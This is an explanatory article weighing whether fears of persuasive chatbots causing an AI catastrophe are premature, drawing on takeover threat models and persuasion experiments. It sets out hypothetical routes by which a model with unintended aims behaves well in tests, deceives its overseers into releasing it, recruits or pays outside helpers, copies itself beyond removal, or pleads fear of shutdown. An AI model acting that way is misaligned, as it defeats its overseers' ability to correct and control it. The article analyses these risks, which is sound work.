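# Persuasive chatbots and the fear of an AI catastrophe: is the fear premature?

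## What is the worry, and what would it mean to call it premature?

The fear that persuasive chatbots could help bring about a catastrophe became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It combines two older concerns, that machines might learn to influence people too well and that artificial intelligence (AI) systems might one day escape human control. Critics often call the fear premature, but they can mean quite different things by the word, and evidence against one of those claims may not count against the others.

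### Why chatbots talk fluently and agreeably

A large language model (a model, for short) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A chatbot is a product that lets people talk with a model. ChatGPT is a chatbot, and GPT-4o is one of the models it has used.

In the first stage of training, the system processes many passages of human writing, predicts which fragment of text comes next at each point, and adjusts its internal numbers when the prediction is poor. To predict sermons, forum quarrels and sales copy well, it has to learn grammar, style and something about how people argue. This stage therefore produces fluent writing and a good deal of rhetorical skill.

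Developers then train the model on sample conversations and human judgements. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A separate system, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score highly, so what people like to hear shapes what the model produces.

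Many researchers blame this step for sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters favour answers that accept a user's premise, the reward model can learn to treat agreement as good, and further training against that reward strengthens the pattern. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an earlier analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

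That story is probably too simple. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found no general preference for flattery in three sets of human comparisons. Raters often preferred agreement when the user's claim was valid, which is reasonable, but a model could still learn from this to agree more generally. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked several models through successive stages of training and found that one form of sycophancy was already high before any training on ratings. In one of the models, Tülu 3, the ratings stage added 7.2 percentage points, but most of the increase came earlier. Agreeableness seems to come from both the text and the ratings, though nobody has settled how much comes from each. Agreeing with people is also different from changing their minds, though it may win their trust or harden a view they already held.

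### The terms of the worry

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or not. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats manipulation as one part of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them. The study classes deception as a special case of manipulation. Coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, is something else.

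Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the two as overlapping and stresses that manipulation often works covertly. The wider usage, which includes manipulation, suits the experiments better because researchers cannot tell from a changed answer on a questionnaire how the change came about. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, even though they set out to study manipulation. They also separate two harms. An attempt at manipulation wrongs a person even if it fails, but a harmful outcome occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

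An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction, caused by or through AI. One kind is a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world and people can no longer stop them. People could also cause a catastrophe while still controlling the AI systems, for example by using them to provoke a war between nuclear powers.

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) splits the takeover scenario into two events. AI systems first take control, then use it in a way that proves catastrophic. Baum notes that the loss of control would be momentous even if no disaster followed. Persuasion matters mainly for the first event. A system that exists only as software can do more if people act for it, knowingly or not, and Baum lists the ability to get people to do so among those a takeover may require.

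He also observes that language models were "arguably" the first real AI systems to raise fear of a takeover. Earlier writers had mostly discussed hypothetical future machines. The difference matters for judging the fear, because researchers can test how an existing model affects people's opinions.

The worry fits into one sentence: language models are becoming very persuasive, some person or some AI system will use that persuasiveness to get people to believe or do things, and the result will be a catastrophe. All three parts have to hold. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a 90% chance to models becoming very persuasive, a 50% chance to a serious attempt to exploit this if they do, and a 2% chance to a catastrophe if anyone or anything makes the attempt. The chance of the whole chain is then

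0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.009,

or just under 1%. A sceptic will point out that most of the doubt sits in the step from use to catastrophe, about which experiments with chatbots reveal least. A defender of the fear will answer that nearly one chance in a hundred is alarming when civilisation is at stake. Baum makes a related point: extreme risks can deserve analysis even where experts agree that the probability is minimal, since the experts may be mistaken.

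### Three meanings of "premature"

Critics who call the fear premature may simply mean that AI models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe. In 2023 a researcher at UMass Boston's Applied Ethics Center wrote in The Conversation that catastrophic anxieties about AI were "overblown and misdirected" and that the technology was "simply nowhere near" able to do the damage of a pandemic or a nuclear war. The argument, which had little to do with persuasion, was that AI systems of the time could not work out the chain of goals a disaster would require and had no independent access to enough critical infrastructure.

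People who deny that AI is able to cause a catastrophe may doubt that it is persuasive enough, or they may doubt that it has the other things a catastrophe would require, such as planning and access. The doubt about persuasiveness has become hard to sustain for text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that models shifted participants' views on UK policy further than elite competitive debaters did. That result does not address the doubts about planning and access.

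A critic can also accept that models are persuasive but deny that this would bring catastrophe. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that models persuade well in experiments but considers this the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. If he is right, models could become steadily more persuasive without bringing a catastrophe much closer. Someone who thinks that talk could *never* bring down a civilisation believes the fear is mistaken rather than premature, but Simon limits his claim to the foreseeable future.

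Another view is that it is too early to act, but this is incomplete without saying which action is meant. In 2024, Baum discussed a proposal by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for a worldwide moratorium on new models, which states would enforce by airstrikes on data centres if necessary. He replied that such a policy could raise the risk of nuclear war, and that current models may not merit it because they did not appear close to causing a takeover. He thought it was too early for drastic restrictions, but he wanted people to watch for warning signs and be ready for stronger measures, because precautions may be impossible once a takeover has happened.

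So a person can reject one of these claims and accept another. Baum thought that the models of 2024 lacked the ability but that there was still work to do immediately. Simon accepts that models can persuade but doubts the consequences. Someone else might believe that models persuade well and could cause a catastrophe, yet oppose new rules because nobody knows which ones would help. Another person may consider today's models harmless but want legislation now because it takes years.

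Claims about what chatbots can do, and what would follow, are factual, even when the facts are hard to get. Whether to act also depends on what a measure costs, how long it takes and which mistakes people could later undo. An impressive experiment on persuasion can refute the claim that models cannot persuade people but do little to settle when to act.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Take an invented experiment. Participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 (none) to 100 (complete), and the average is 40. The researchers then divide them at random. One half chats with a model under instructions to argue for the policy, and average agreement in that half rises to 52. The other half is the control group, whose conversation is not meant to persuade anyone: they chat about gardening, say, and their average rises to 42. Those 2 points owe nothing to the model's arguments. People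 may simply answer a little differently the second time. The persuasive effect is the rise in the persuaded group beyond the rise in the control group:

(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 percentage points.

Random division makes the two groups start at about the same level, so comparing only the final averages gives the same answer, 52 − 42 = 10. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the effect this way in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. For the 2026 contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three ratings for each policy, and their control group talked with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. Their statistical model also adjusts for each participant's starting view, the issue and the number of conversations the participant had already had. They preregistered the experiments, publishing the design and the planned analysis before collecting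 the data, so that they could not later choose an analysis because it gave a better result.

The measured size of an effect depends on the comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that leaned towards one side instead of a conversation. If such cards had raised agreement from 40 to 47 in the invented experiment, the measured effect of the same persuasive chat would have been 5 points instead of 10, even though the model was just as persuasive.

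An average also doesn't show how many people moved. An average shift of ten points can mean that everyone shifted by ten, or that a quarter of the participants shifted by forty and the rest didn't shift at all. Simon likens a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it. Such a change could matter in a close vote, but it falls far short of making someone a believer.

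The measurement was also taken just after the chat, so it can't show whether the change lasted. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again months later, most of the effect had gone.

Getting people to agree is also different from getting them to act. The same researchers point to earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated, so a model that shifts opinions strongly may not change what people do. They therefore ran a separate test of behaviour, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity.

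Parting with a pound is a small sacrifice, whereas in a takeover scenario a chatbot might have to persuade an engineer to break a security rule, despite training and the advice of colleagues. Ethical limits keep experiments well below such stakes. Akbulut and colleagues note that inducing real harm in an experiment on people would be indefensible, so they use mild stand-ins. It is a matter of judgement how far results from low-stakes conversations apply to a person with strong reasons to refuse.

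Finally, the models in these experiments argued because researchers had told them to, so the persuasive effects measure ability rather than propensity, which is what a model tends to do unasked. A 10-point effect is direct evidence about what a campaigner or a swindler could do with a model, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would try to influence anyone for its own ends.

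## How could a persuasive chatbot lead to a catastrophe?

Writers on AI risk describe at least four routes from persuasion to catastrophe. A model with aims of its own might win over the people responsible for controlling it, or it might persuade outsiders to give it money and help. Politicians or companies might use obedient models to seize and keep power. A society might also come to rely so heavily on persuasive models that it could no longer recognise a danger and agree on a response, without anyone having intended harm. Each route also depends on other steps, and persuasion is usually not the step most likely to fail.

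### A model persuades the people in charge of it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary from an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that he thought would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which could help the system to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the decisions it needs. The others are improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Some models now beat champion debaters, but that falls far short of this standard.

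Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes do with less. His argument doesn't need a superintelligence or a single dominant system, only models that are better than the best people at something that brings power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out his premises and counts persuasion and manipulation among the skills in question. With persuasion in the leading role, the argument runs like this:

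1. Developers build a model that outdoes the best people at some skill that brings power, and that can plan with a fairly accurate picture of what more power would let it do.
2. Training leaves the model with aims that its developers did not intend, and more power would help it to achieve them.
3. The model convinces the people who decide on its release, or on its access to other systems, that it is safe.
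4. After release it gains power faster than people can take it back, until humanity has lost control for good.
5. That loss of control ruins humanity's future.

The claim about unintended aims rests on two of Bostrom's ideas. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reconstruction of his argument, lists them as separate premises. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence does not determine its aims, so a very capable model could pursue almost anything. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different aims call for the same means. For example, money, computing power and staying switched on would help with both curing cancer and winning at chess.

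A model may not need much eloquence to convince the people in charge that it is safe. If it could pursue its aims more easily after release, its best policy would be to behave well in every test, whatever those aims were. Good test results would then be poor evidence of what it would do later. Carlsmith adds that such a model would also have a reason to appeal to people's moral concern about how they treat AI systems, whether or not that concern is justified.

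The model's usefulness would also persuade people to use it despite the risk. Carlsmith imagines scientists who engineer chimpanzees cleverer than any human, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for designing vaccines and military strategies. The chimpanzees would seize power if they got the chance. He thinks people would still find it very hard not to use them in a pandemic, and anyone who refused would lose ground to rivals who didn't.

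*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum contribution, argues that the heads of AI companies would be the obvious first targets, because their job selects for people who expect AI to turn out well and because people are biased towards things they helped to create. This is a guess about their character, but it highlights how few people a model might need to convince. Yudkowsky has played an AI trying to talk its keeper into releasing it, and reports winning some of these games, but they are weak evidence because he has kept the transcripts private.

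The weakest step is the one from release to lasting control. A chatbot that wins over its supervisor gains access, but that is far from running the world. In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in the reading-group summary, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom expected a supercomputer to compare to humans as a human compares to a mouse. Davis asks whether the better comparison might be an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant has a much larger brain but doesn't rule over mice. *AI Risks* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023), which criticises the focus on extinction, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks for the view that such dangers will not come suddenly and that people will have time to change course.

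Carlsmith accepts a good part of this. He thinks people might well catch such attempts, and some would be easy to stop, as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Defenders would have their own AI, and a frightening failure could lead to recalls, new laws or international bans. But he doubts that warnings would be enough, pointing out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and the problem is still growing. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies that they can detect. More capable models would then produce fewer visible failures even if the underlying problem remained, and some companies would press on because their rivals were doing so. Brooks's reassurance is therefore weaker against the skilful models that this route to catastrophe supposes.

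### Outsiders give a model money, access or labour

The people who act for a model don't have to work for its developer. Baum counts trade, distraction and coercion, as well as persuasion and deception, among the ways in which a system could get help. Carlsmith suggests that a model could pay people (including some who are willing to break the law), make them promises, persuade them or threaten them. It might raise the money by selling services, investing, stealing or gaining influence over someone rich. The steps are then:

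1. A model with unintended aims communicates with outsiders, and its operators do not notice or do not mind.
2. Some of these people give it money, labour or access to computer systems, knowingly or not.
3. What the early helpers provide brings in more helpers, while the authorities fail to notice or to act.
4. The model's position becomes so strong that people cannot shut it down.
5. It can then compel human cooperation or do without it, and it uses this freedom in a way that proves catastrophic.

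An AI system may need only ordinary social skill to recruit its first human helpers. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader suggested that plenty of money and a human-level ability to manipulate people would probably be enough to get AI researchers to work for a system. In *Persuasion Tools*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) points out that fraudsters who phone people under a false identity are surprisingly effective, while automated scam messages are far cheaper but much less effective. A model might match the callers' skill at the low cost of automated messages.

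Some people may help a chatbot out of sympathy. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (2023), the historian Yuval Noah Harari recalls Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job for declaring in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari asks what else people might do for a chatbot if they will risk a lucrative job for one. The case shows that even someone who works on a chatbot can become loyal to it. But Lemoine gave LaMDA no money or power, and one case is weak evidence of how common such loyalty would be.

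The harder part is growing without provoking a response. A swindler can ignore a thousand refusals because each does him almost no harm, but a single person who reports a power-seeking system to the police could start a search. Carlsmith notes that some of what the system would need, such as laboratories and factories, is large and easy to notice. He adds that if it had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, people might find it very difficult to remove even after discovering it.

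Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 462* (2026) that most of the extreme scenarios require AI systems that no longer need humans at all. This last step may be a long way off. Clark cites an interview in which the forecaster Ajeya Cotra thought that AI systems could be running their own mines, factories and robots without human labour within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in the same interview, put the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10%. Until it happens, people can stop working for the machines if they realise they need to. Persuasion would matter most in this period, because it could keep them working.

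### Why time may matter more than eloquence

Any plan to recruit helpers has to overcome people's wariness of strangers. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes reasons that our ancestors had strong evolutionary reasons to avoid being easy to manipulate, so an untrusted party should have no simple trick for changing what people do in important matters. The evidence she reviews fits this. Political canvassing seemed to have small effects, if any. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017, and where researchers had measured an effect of propaganda, it was roughly one or two percentage points of the vote. MKUltra, the CIA's attempt to develop mind control, had little success.

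But canvassers and broadcasters give each person very little time, and Barnes argues that a shortage of personal attention has always limited persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than campaigns do, though she concedes that good data on this are hard to find. No campaign can give every voter as much attention as a friend would, but a model can talk with millions of people at once, for as long as they like. Its influence could therefore become very large even if, minute for minute, it was no more persuasive than a charismatic and opinionated spouse.

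Barnes describes three levels of ability that would worry her. With "highly competent persuasion", people could talk to a system for as long as they wished, knowing it might be lying, and about half would trust it above their other sources for the next few days. A "companion bot" would work over months. About half of its users would form an emotional bond with it, and it would affect their opinions roughly as a charismatic partner does, except that someone else could choose which opinions it encouraged. An "assistant bot" would earn trust by being right about everyday things that people can check. About half of its users would then believe it about things they can't check and let it filter their news.

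Such a system doesn't need to convert anyone permanently if people trust it and come back before the effect wears off. So even if an experiment finds that the effect of one conversation fades over months, the effect might not fade in someone who talks to the same model every day.

Developers could train for persuasion fairly easily. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for five million hours of human time, or 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions. Barnes thinks harm could also happen by accident, because training on customers' reactions encourages sycophancy, which entrenches people's existing misconceptions.

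She estimated the chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort could make each technology possible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. She gave highly competent persuasion 15%, and the companion and the assistant 30% each, though she called the numbers "very made-up". Once AI systems could plan like that, she thought, persuasion would be just one of their tools, and people should worry about power-seeking instead.

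Her scenarios for the ten years after 2021 run from pessimistic to optimistic. In the pessimistic one, 30% of young single people have a regular AI companion after five years, and advertisers pay for the service. When companies face the threat of regulation, they try to win sympathy by having the companions say they are afraid of being modified or shut down. In the central scenario, about 1% of people have given money to a cult built around an AI or regularly talk with its chatbot, while ordinary assistants give users good arguments for whatever they already think. In the optimistic one, people ridicule clumsy state propaganda, and most people in democracies prefer AI systems that are certified as truthful.

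Barnes thought the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from more standard failures, in which powerful systems pursue aims nobody intended. She also suggested another way of counting, by which about a quarter of the catastrophes that resemble those failures would involve society-wide persuasion.

Much of her argument depends on the comparison with a spouse, which may not hold. Spouses influence each other partly because they share a home, money and friends, and each has something to lose by misleading the other. A person can spend as many hours with a chatbot as with a spouse, but has few of these ties to it. Later experiments also complicate her starting point, since they show that a single conversation with a model can noticeably shift opinions on policy. But her claim about strangers mainly concerned important changes in behavior, and a shift of some points on a questionnaire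 does not refute it.

### People in power use persuasive models

In a reply to Barnes, Kokotajlo said that she had concentrated on exotic possibilities and neglected mundane ones that were bad enough. He imagined a world without any companion bots, in which one censor with AI assistance does the work of hundreds and propaganda is twice as effective as before. If an hour a week of partisan material used to move people 2 percentile points towards an ideology, similar material would now move them 4. The figures are illustrative, but the scenario shows that a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its owner wants:

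1. Persuasive models give whoever controls them a large advantage in shaping opinion.
2. A government, party or company has better models than its opponents, or denies them access to good ones.
3. It uses the models on the public, for instance through assistants and tutors that people already trust.
4. Courts, voters, the press and the security forces fail to stop it from taking power or keeping it.
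5. Its rule becomes so widespread and lasting, or so reckless, that the harm reaches the scale of civilisation.

Clark similarly concluded from the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues that those who control AI that can out-persuade people can change society. If the market decides who gets this ability, he expects much more effective advertising. If governments keep it for themselves, authoritarian regimes could use it to stay in power. Barnes feared that highly persuasive AI might make such regimes stable. Even Schneier and Sanders, who are impatient with talk of extinction, see the debate about AI as a contest over power and want to constrain people who would use the technology to gain more power. The motives in this scenario are human, so it can worry people who doubt that a model could have aims of its own.

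Attempts to control what people read and what chatbots tell them are better documented than their success in controlling opinion. Barnes cites estimates that Chinese party workers write about 500 million social media posts, or 0.5% of the total, and thinks this work is well suited to automation. In 2017 the operators of two Chinese chatbots, XiaoBing and BabyQ, took them down and modified them so that they would stop criticising the party. Barnes also cites research on data from 2016 that found no automation in Chinese state propaganda, and she was unsure how much Russia's online campaigns had achieved.

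The most doubtful part of this scenario is that courts, voters and security forces would fail to stop the takeover. Opponents will usually have models too. Hackenburg and colleagues, in a passage that Clark quotes, suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities, activists and people without lawyers compete with richer rivals. Rulers also depend on soldiers, police and money, and a would-be dictator who lacks them has to persuade people who have strong reasons to refuse.

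This objection is stronger for open societies than for closed ones. A government that already controls the police and can block foreign models only has to make opposition a little harder to organise than it is now, which doesn't require winning a fair argument. Even so, one national dictatorship, however cruel, would not be an AI catastrophe in the sense of harm to civilisation as a whole unless it spread or blundered into something like a nuclear war.

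### A society loses its ability to judge danger

Harari mainly fears that AI will shape the culture people live in, which could happen without a dictator or a rebellious model. He calls language the operating system of civilisation because money, laws and religions exist only as long as people tell and believe the stories behind them. He argues that AI will gain this influence if models become better than the average person at telling stories and writing laws and scriptures. Trying to change a chatbot's opinion in an online argument is a waste of time, but the chatbot can refine its message until it persuades the person. Chatbots could also form intimate relationships with millions of people and use those relationships to influence votes and purchases. Some users might treat a single AI adviser as an oracle and stop reading newspapers. Harari describes democracy as a conversation and argues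 that it could not survive if AI destroyed people's ability to talk meaningfully with one another.

Harari moves quickly from what models might do to the end of democracy, and he gives no estimate of how likely it is. Kokotajlo is more cautious. He thought that persuasion tools would improve gradually while defences improved as well, and he did not expect AI propaganda to drive the world insane. But he worried that even a modest decline in collective judgement could make it harder for a society to notice and deal with new dangers while AI was creating some, and could make wars and revolutions more likely. He gave a 5% chance that this problem was more important than the better-known problem of making AI systems pursue the right aims.

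His explanation treats ideologies as competitors for followers. True ideas have some advantage in this competition, because reality tends to expose false ones. Persuasion tools would help an ideology to keep its members and recruit new ones whether or not it was true, which would weaken that advantage. The groups with the best tools would grow, and the world might end up with fewer and more powerful ideologies. Barnes adds that people who feared manipulation by a rival group's AI would shut themselves and their children off from outside material, which would isolate the groups further. As a chain, the argument has these steps:

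1. Very many people depend on models for news, advice or company.
2. The models lead their beliefs away from the truth, because owners want this, because users reward agreement or because ideologies use the models to recruit.
3. The errors do not cancel out, and the usual sources of correction lose their hold.
4. Society fails to recognise a serious danger, or cannot agree on what to do about it.
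5. The danger turns into a catastrophe that a society with better judgement would have prevented.

The third step is the weakest. Barnes, who shares the worry, thinks that most past alarms about declining public judgement were mistaken, and that social media probably did not increase political polarisation. Kokotajlo mentions suggestions that the printing press helped to cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the twentieth century. But printing also spread science, and civilisation survived both inventions. It is also unclear whether relying on models would make judgement worse. If a popular assistant is right more often than the gossip and headlines it replaces, its users will be better informed, though they may all make the same mistakes when it is wrong.

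This route also requires some other danger to cause the catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster this century is 10%, and poorer judgement raises it to 11%. The percentage point added by persuasion would be a serious harm, but a critic could fairly object to calling the whole 11% a risk from chatbots.

Dependence on AI could lead to disaster without any persuasion. In the gradual takeover that Baum describes, people entrust more and more of the economy and infrastructure to AI systems because automation is profitable. Eventually they no longer oversee the systems and cannot remove them without great suffering. A persuasive assistant might make each decision to automate easier, but profit alone could be enough to lead people to automate.

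### What happens when the steps are multiplied

Each of these chains has five steps, so it is tempting to give every step a probability and multiply. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole chain is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. At 90% for each step the result is about 59%. Someone who answers "perhaps, perhaps not" to every question will therefore nearly dismiss the catastrophe, while someone who finds every step likely will expect it. The number of steps is also a matter of choice. If an analyst splits one step in two and again answers 50% to both parts out of habit, the total halves although nothing in the world has changed.

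Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such multiplication the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multiple stage fallacy*, which reposts his account, uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages at 50% each come to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, which alone does not prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that by late March prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%, which would require something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who considers such high figures overconfident on principle can push the probability of anything towards zero.

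His main technical complaint, which *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, is that people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose there is an even chance that the world's safeguards against AI turn out to be weak. If they are weak, each of the five steps has a 90% chance, and if they are strong, each has a 10% chance. Someone who looks at any one step alone will correctly give it 50%, and multiplying five of these figures gives 3%. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, and the right answer is

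0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30,

which is about ten times as high. Dependence between steps can also lower the total. If a model's first success alarms the public, the next step may become much harder, as Carlsmith expects in many cases.

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate about a 5% chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Both figures include many ways of gaining power besides persuasion, so they can't be used as estimates of the risk from persuasive chatbots alone.

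A low probability for one route can also mislead, because there are four routes. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. But they aren't independent. The routes in which a model persuades its supervisors or recruits outsiders both require it to have unintended aims, so better training could block both. If the four could only happen together, the chance of at least one happening would still be 5%.

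*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite mistake, in which someone lists many routes to disaster, slightly overestimates their probabilities and adds them up. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 65%, not the 100% that adding gives.

The arithmetic is more useful for judging how much a new finding should change someone's mind. Suppose someone already thinks there is a 90% chance that models are persuasive enough, and an experiment then makes that person certain of it. If their other estimates stay the same, the probability of the whole chain rises by only a ninth. Evidence that raised the chance of lasting control from 10% to 20% would double the probability of the whole chain.

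## How persuasive are current models compared with people?

Until about 2025, experiments usually found AI systems and people about equally persuasive. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference. The AI systems in such research had roles like virtual assistant, robot journalist or doctor. Few of the experiments can have involved a chatbot like today's, because ChatGPT was so new. According to CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong, people had some advantage over AI in influencing participants' perceptions and intentions, especially among those aged 25 to 40.

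Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked only at language models and again found no overall difference between them and people. The estimate was g = 0.02, which means 2% of the typical spread in individual answers. If answers typically spread by 25 points on a 100-point scale, that is half a point. But the meta-analysis included only 7 studies, and their results varied widely. The choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together explained about 82% of the variation between studies. An average over such different set-ups is a poor guide to what a strong model can do under favourable conditions, which is what the fear is about.

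### Contests with ordinary people

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes, either against another participant or against GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, and could use these details to tailor arguments.

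When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with an ordinary human opponent. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644). Without the details, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Human opponents who received the same details did no better than those who didn't.

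Salvi and colleagues first concluded that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal information than without it. But *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in that comparison. The P-value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce such a difference, was 0.07 instead of 0.04, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than people, but it doesn't show that the information was the reason.

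GPT-4 also had a handicap in these debates. Its instructions allowed it only one or two sentences at each stage, while its human opponents wrote more. In later experiments, models without such a limit did much better.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared human persuaders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or the model. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. To give human persuaders a reason to try hard, the study paid them whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

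Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. These rates include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so quiz scores are easier to interpret. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. When the persuader argued for the right answers, the score rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a person. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, it fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a person. Claude's deception therefore lowered the score by 15.1 points, about twice as much as a human persuader's did.

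Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each quiz question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After participants had firmly rejected one of its false arguments, they followed it 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Rejecting a human persuader's false argument made no such difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the design forced Claude to argue for wrong answers about half of the time, which gave people many chances to catch it. A model that lied only when it really mattered would give them far fewer chances.

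The result also depended on the model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the quiz with DeepSeek v3, the model was significantly better than people only at deception. This comparison is weaker because they reused the human persuaders from the earlier experiment.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, against 20 experienced debaters. Independent raters judged 100 formal debates and gave the model 51.2% of the wins. It came sixth out of 21 on average performance, with its best marks for clarity, confidence and formality. So even a model from 2024 could compete with experienced debaters, but it was not clearly better than them.

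### What makes one model more persuasive than another

In the largest of these investigations, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes models persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved them by about 9. Earlier studies may have underestimated how persuasive models can be, partly because many of them used single messages.

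The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it was given about the participant. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Effect without the change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much computing in training (projected) | 10.6 | 3.2 |
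| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| A reward model for persuasion, added to open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward model for persuasion, added to AI companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive, but the gain was modest relative to the extra computing. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed in persuasiveness by more than the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing. OpenAI did not publish what it changed in the later training, so outsiders can't tell which change made the difference.

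The researchers also trained models to be more persuasive. They built a reward model like the one used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest score. Training models to imitate thousands of successful conversations did not clearly make them more persuasive.

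The reward model raised the effect of a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Such small models can run on a laptop, so restricting the largest models would not stop small groups from using persuasive AI. The companies' models gained much less, perhaps because their draft replies are very similar, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

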